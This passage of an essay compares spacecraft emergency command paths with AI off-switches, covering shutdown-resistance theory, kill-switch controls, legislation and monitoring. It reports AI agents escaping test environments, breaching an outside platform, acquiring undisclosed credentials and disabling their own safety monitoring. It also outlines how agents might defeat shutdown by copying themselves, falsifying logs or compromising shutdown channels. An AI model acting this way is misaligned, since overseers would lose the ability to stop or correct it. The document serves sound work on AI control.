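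The proofs hold only if the button sometimes fails early in training, because a learner that people always stopped in some situation could never explore what comes next. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a press works 90% of the time on the learner's 100th visit to a situation and 99% of the time on its 10,000th.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an ideal learner, one that can cope with any deterministic, computable environment, can be made not to resist interruption. This is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the paper assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward, and an agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no obvious reason to protect the button used to interrupt it. The paper also leaves open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly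 without first estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

### How far the theorems reach

More recent work has tried to establish how common resistance to shutdown would be. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of AI agent governance, notes the practical difficulty that patience makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

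One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this leaves out the request to shut down. An agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. Thorstad compares it to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

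This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. It is less reassuring about a system with a faulty goal, because Carey's example shows that such a system may give the request no weight. Thorstad accepts that a request would not move an agent with little concern for human preferences, but thinks people who expect catastrophe need to argue for that premise separately.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favours shutdown in the new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because trained systems do carry lessons over to new situations, though imperfectly.

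Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes of different lengths, and so no reason to prolong their operation. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave almost exactly this way, but he objects that the agents also give up harmless benefits. If pressing a button lengthens a game and gives access to more coins, such an agent still chooses the longer game only about half the time, however many coins it offers. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents would be to resist shutdown without the training, which the theorists dispute.

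*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game by adding moves that block or cause shutdown. As in Thornley's work, the agent has incomplete preferences, so it does not rank every pair of outcomes. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

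*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal will count human override as a loss, and treats the off-switch game as the strongest reply to that argument. It conjectures that trained systems usually end up with settled goals, but acknowledges rival views. Paul Christiano, for example, holds that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance.

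The theorems cannot settle which of these views is right, because they assume an agent whose goals and decision rule are known, and neither is known for a trained language model. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the standard design for such models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In the tests that Thorstad reviews, some language models' compliance with shutdown depended heavily on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction. None of these theoretical models of shutdown includes that factor.

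## How the spacecraft path resembles and differs from an AI off-switch

The theoretical models mostly assume that pressing the button stops the agent. On a spacecraft, engineers can trace the wire that makes this true. A large AI system, by contrast, runs across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The "kill switch" policymakers refer to is in practice a collection of controls that belong to different organisations.

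### What people can cut

Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term "intervention owner" for whoever can operate a control, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the main controls as a ladder that ends with electrical power, the least precise and most costly thing to cut. The table follows their ladder and adds two options that Axios describes, stopping a single task and licensing chips:

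| What people can cut | Who holds the control | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One task or agent | The company that runs the agent | Other copies keep running |
| Accounts and credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| The model on the developer's servers | Developer | Copies run on servers that the developer does not control |
| All servers in a data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
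| Network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operators | One missed connection |
| Grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers in another country |
| Chip licences (a proposal) | Whoever issues the licences | Chips without the mechanism, or a way around it |

Companies already sell controls of the first two kinds. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but an agent with other credentials would presumably be unaffected.

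Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres have backup supplies to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which these supplies did so. Someone also has to shut off the backup, so the shutdown still depends on the data-centre operator.

The chip proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which in 2024 suggested chips that run only with a valid authorisation. A spacecraft carries on unless a pulse command arrives, whereas a licensed chip would stop unless its authorisation was renewed, so an agent that blocked the renewal would shut itself down. Licensing would also create a new kind of lockout, because a failure at the licensing authority could stop every chip that depends on it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated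 attempts to get around them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism.

More drastic options exist for a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. In a paper for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer explored three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. The first two would also disable or disconnect many unrelated systems.

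### Who may order a stop

Spacecraft operators own both the spacecraft and the switch. With AI, the person who wants a system stopped may have to order someone else to stop it, and the legal power to give that order mostly doesn't exist.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, such as recruitment or medical devices. The article does not require the button to work independently of the AI software, nor does it define a safe state.

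Article 14 does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the duties the European Commission proposed to delay. The Council of the EU gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027*. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* gives August 2028 as the deadline for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and vehicles.

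In the United States, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's power fast enough. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would partly change this. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend accounts and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

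The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. In a scenario from the Colgan paper, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The firm might well earn too little for the bill to apply, and the developer has the revenue but no control over the agent or its hardware. The department could widen the definitions by rule, but probably only after someone had noticed the gap.

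California's government recommended similar powers in November 2026. The proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and verified shutdown protocols at each company. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that month that neither these proposals nor those in Congress were law.

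The British government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September 2026, saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a fair objection to a national switch for systems that run abroad, but a weaker one in the country where most of the servers are.

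### Where the two are alike

A command decoder works in an emergency because crashed flight software cannot change it. AI controls can be judged by the same test, which is whether the system they are meant to stop can change them. A circuit breaker passes this test if its controls are on a separate network. A pause function that runs on the same machines as the agent may fail because, as Colgan and colleagues warn, a capable agent could compromise the computers that carry the shutdown order.

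A simple control is also easier to test than the software it stops. Engineers can run every instruction of a pulse unit, and a relay that cuts power to a rack of servers has even fewer states. No one can run a language model through every possible input. AI operators have an advantage over spacecraft engineers because they can test the switch on one rack at a time throughout the switch's life. They may not do so, and Bureau of AI asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedures that the new laws would rely on.

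Fixed commands are useful for the same reason. Some language models' compliance with shutdown has depended on how researchers worded the instruction, but a relay does not interpret wording. An operator who is unsure whether the first command arrived can also safely send it again.

A stop order needs its own status signal. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions to settle before issuing one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the government would then check by audit, telemetry or on-site inspection. The closest equivalent to a spacecraft's high-priority telemetry would be a power meter or network monitor that the AI system cannot write to. Such a device can show that the monitored servers have stopped, but not whether a copy is running elsewhere.

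Both kinds of switch are open to misuse. An undated forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, proposes remote kill switches for whole data centres, with access for developers, company leaders, board members and politicians. It lists as an advantage that any one of them could threaten a shutdown if the company ignored safety criteria. But anyone who stole one holder's access could make the same threat. If each of ten holders has an independent 1% chance a year of losing access to an attacker, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Requiring two holders to act together cuts the risk to about 0.4%, but someone then has to reach two of them in an emergency.

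### A fault does not plan

Engineers who add backups to a spacecraft count on failures being mostly accidental and independent. Colgan and colleagues name four ways the milder methods of stopping an AI could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against the developer, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would occur together in one of every 10,000 emergencies on average. But a capable system could bring about all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge, and an adversarial system would try to, which would make the system what reliability engineers call a common cause of the failures.

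Evidence from real agents supports part of this account. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed-off testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, cited the incident as a reason to pass the act that year. California's government counts dozens of recent incidents in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. According to Colgan and colleagues, agents have also acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

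These incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes get past limits people set. They are weaker evidence about off-switches, since none of these accounts describes an agent defeating an order to shut down. Still, they point to a difference from spacecraft, because flight software has never acquired a credential while failing.

### One machine or many copies

A spacecraft's location is normally known, and the operator needs only one copy of a command to get through. An AI system may run as n copies in different places, and the operator has to stop all of them. If the operator has an independent chance p of stopping each copy, the probability of success is

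pⁿ.

Repetition helps the spacecraft operator, but extra copies of an AI make it harder to stop. With an independent 99% chance of stopping each copy, an operator would stop all the copies 90% of the time if there were ten, but only 37% of the time if there were a hundred.

The calculation assumes that each copy takes a separate effort to stop. That is too pessimistic for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where one order might stop a million copies. The relevant n is closer to the number of separate organisations that have to act, which can still be large. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

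Colgan and colleagues think that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. OpenAI has shortened its response time since the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like a watchdog timer, this rule makes intervention the default unless someone responds with a good reason to wait. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

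### What happens after the stop

A hardware-decoded reset is meant to give the operators back a working spacecraft. An AI off-switch may only take something away.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider moving an operation that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, which would act as something like a redundant unit. This could keep a hospital or a power company running, but an earlier version may have learned the same bad behaviour from similar training, just as both copies of Spirit's software failed on the same directories. Another measure in the bill, disabling a single capability, is closer to Spirit's crippled mode. The bill would also require companies to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so a shutdown would be reversible and investigators could study what went wrong.

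A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait, and the main loss is the work it would have done. Emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as a precedent, also bring a process to a state that engineers have chosen in advance. A widely used AI service, by contrast, has customers who depend on it from minute to minute. McEachran warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) that using such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it. In an article on the bill, Lieu objects that there is currently no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". He wants to restrict a system first and shut it down only if lesser measures are not enough.

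The cost of stopping also affects how soon people will dare to act. Suppose a stop costs C and would prevent a harm of H if the danger is real. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of real danger exceeds

C / H.

If a full shutdown would do a tenth as much damage as the harm it would prevent, operators should wait until they are at least 10% sure that harm is coming. If suspending one group of accounts would do a thousandth as much damage as that harm, they should act at 0.1%. Narrow controls are therefore valuable mainly because operators can justify using them early, while there may still be only a few copies of the AI. But if an agent notices a partial restriction and moves elsewhere, starting small could waste the best chance of stopping it.

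### When nothing looks wrong

When a spacecraft goes silent, its operators know something is wrong, although the cause may be hard to find. A misbehaving AI system may keep answering questions, finishing tasks and reporting that all is well. In the mid-sized firm scenario, the agent supplies falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring doesn't detect the problem.

Tests suggest that detection is a weakness. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time, so its average detection rate was between 23% and 47% per trial. If every attack had had even a 23% chance of detection in each trial, only about three would have escaped all ten. The monitor evidently could not detect some kinds of attack, and running it again would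 not help, much as a second decoder of the same design does not protect against a design error.

People may see an attack without knowing its source. In one exercise, RAND asked participants to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists identifying who or what was responsible as a key need before an international response. Spacecraft controllers, including SOHO's, have also misdiagnosed faults, but they knew which spacecraft to command.

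### Is independent hardware the right model?

The argument for copying the spacecraft design is that a last resort should depend on as little as possible. A decoder and relay largely fit Carey's proposal that shutdown should rely on one small verified module. A physical switch doesn't require anyone to understand the model's goals or trust its reports. Such switches may also need more attention than they get, since Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

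Sceptics can answer that a reliable switch solves the easier part of the problem, because someone must first notice the danger, find every copy of the AI and have the authority to act. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

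A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake between these views. Suppose people notice the danger in time in half of all cases, can then find and reach every copy in half of those, and have a switch that works 90% of the time. They succeed in

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, or 22.5%

of cases. A perfect switch would raise this only to 25%. Noticing the danger in three-quarters of cases, with the original switch, would raise it to about 34%.

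The Hugging Face breach fits the sceptics' account. The agents started in OpenAI's own testing environment, which the company could presumably have shut down. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so it seems to have lacked a warning. The sceptics have the better argument about systems that have already spread or that hide what they are doing. But independent hardware is still the right model for the servers where a developer trains and tests its most capable systems. The developer knows where the copies are on those servers, and a capable agent may learn to defeat a software control first.

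### Which design rules carry over

| Spacecraft rule | Does it suit an AI off-switch? |
|---|---|
| The failed software cannot alter the emergency path | Yes, and the path must also resist deliberate attempts to alter it |
| A command keeps one meaning, and repeats do no harm | Yes |
| Direct measurement confirms the effect | Yes, for servers whose location people know |
| At least two independent routes exist | Yes, but every extra holder is another target for theft or pressure |
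| Operators can disable any automatic protection | Only if the AI system cannot obtain the operators' credentials |
| No command permanently ends the ability to send commands | Partly: people need to keep control of the servers, but may never want to restart the model |
| The spacecraft tries to restore itself after a long silence | No: losing contact with its overseers should stop the system |
| Failure rates of parts give the chance of losing the path | Only for accidental failures |

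Automatic recovery is the spacecraft practice that AI engineers would most need to reverse. Designers want a stopped spacecraft computer to start again, with or without help from the ground. If the software that manages a group of servers did the same for a stopped agent, it would undo the shutdown within seconds. The off-switch therefore has to hold its position until authorised people release it, even through a power cut. A latching relay does this, whereas the bits that put Spirit into crippled mode disappeared every night when the rover switched off.
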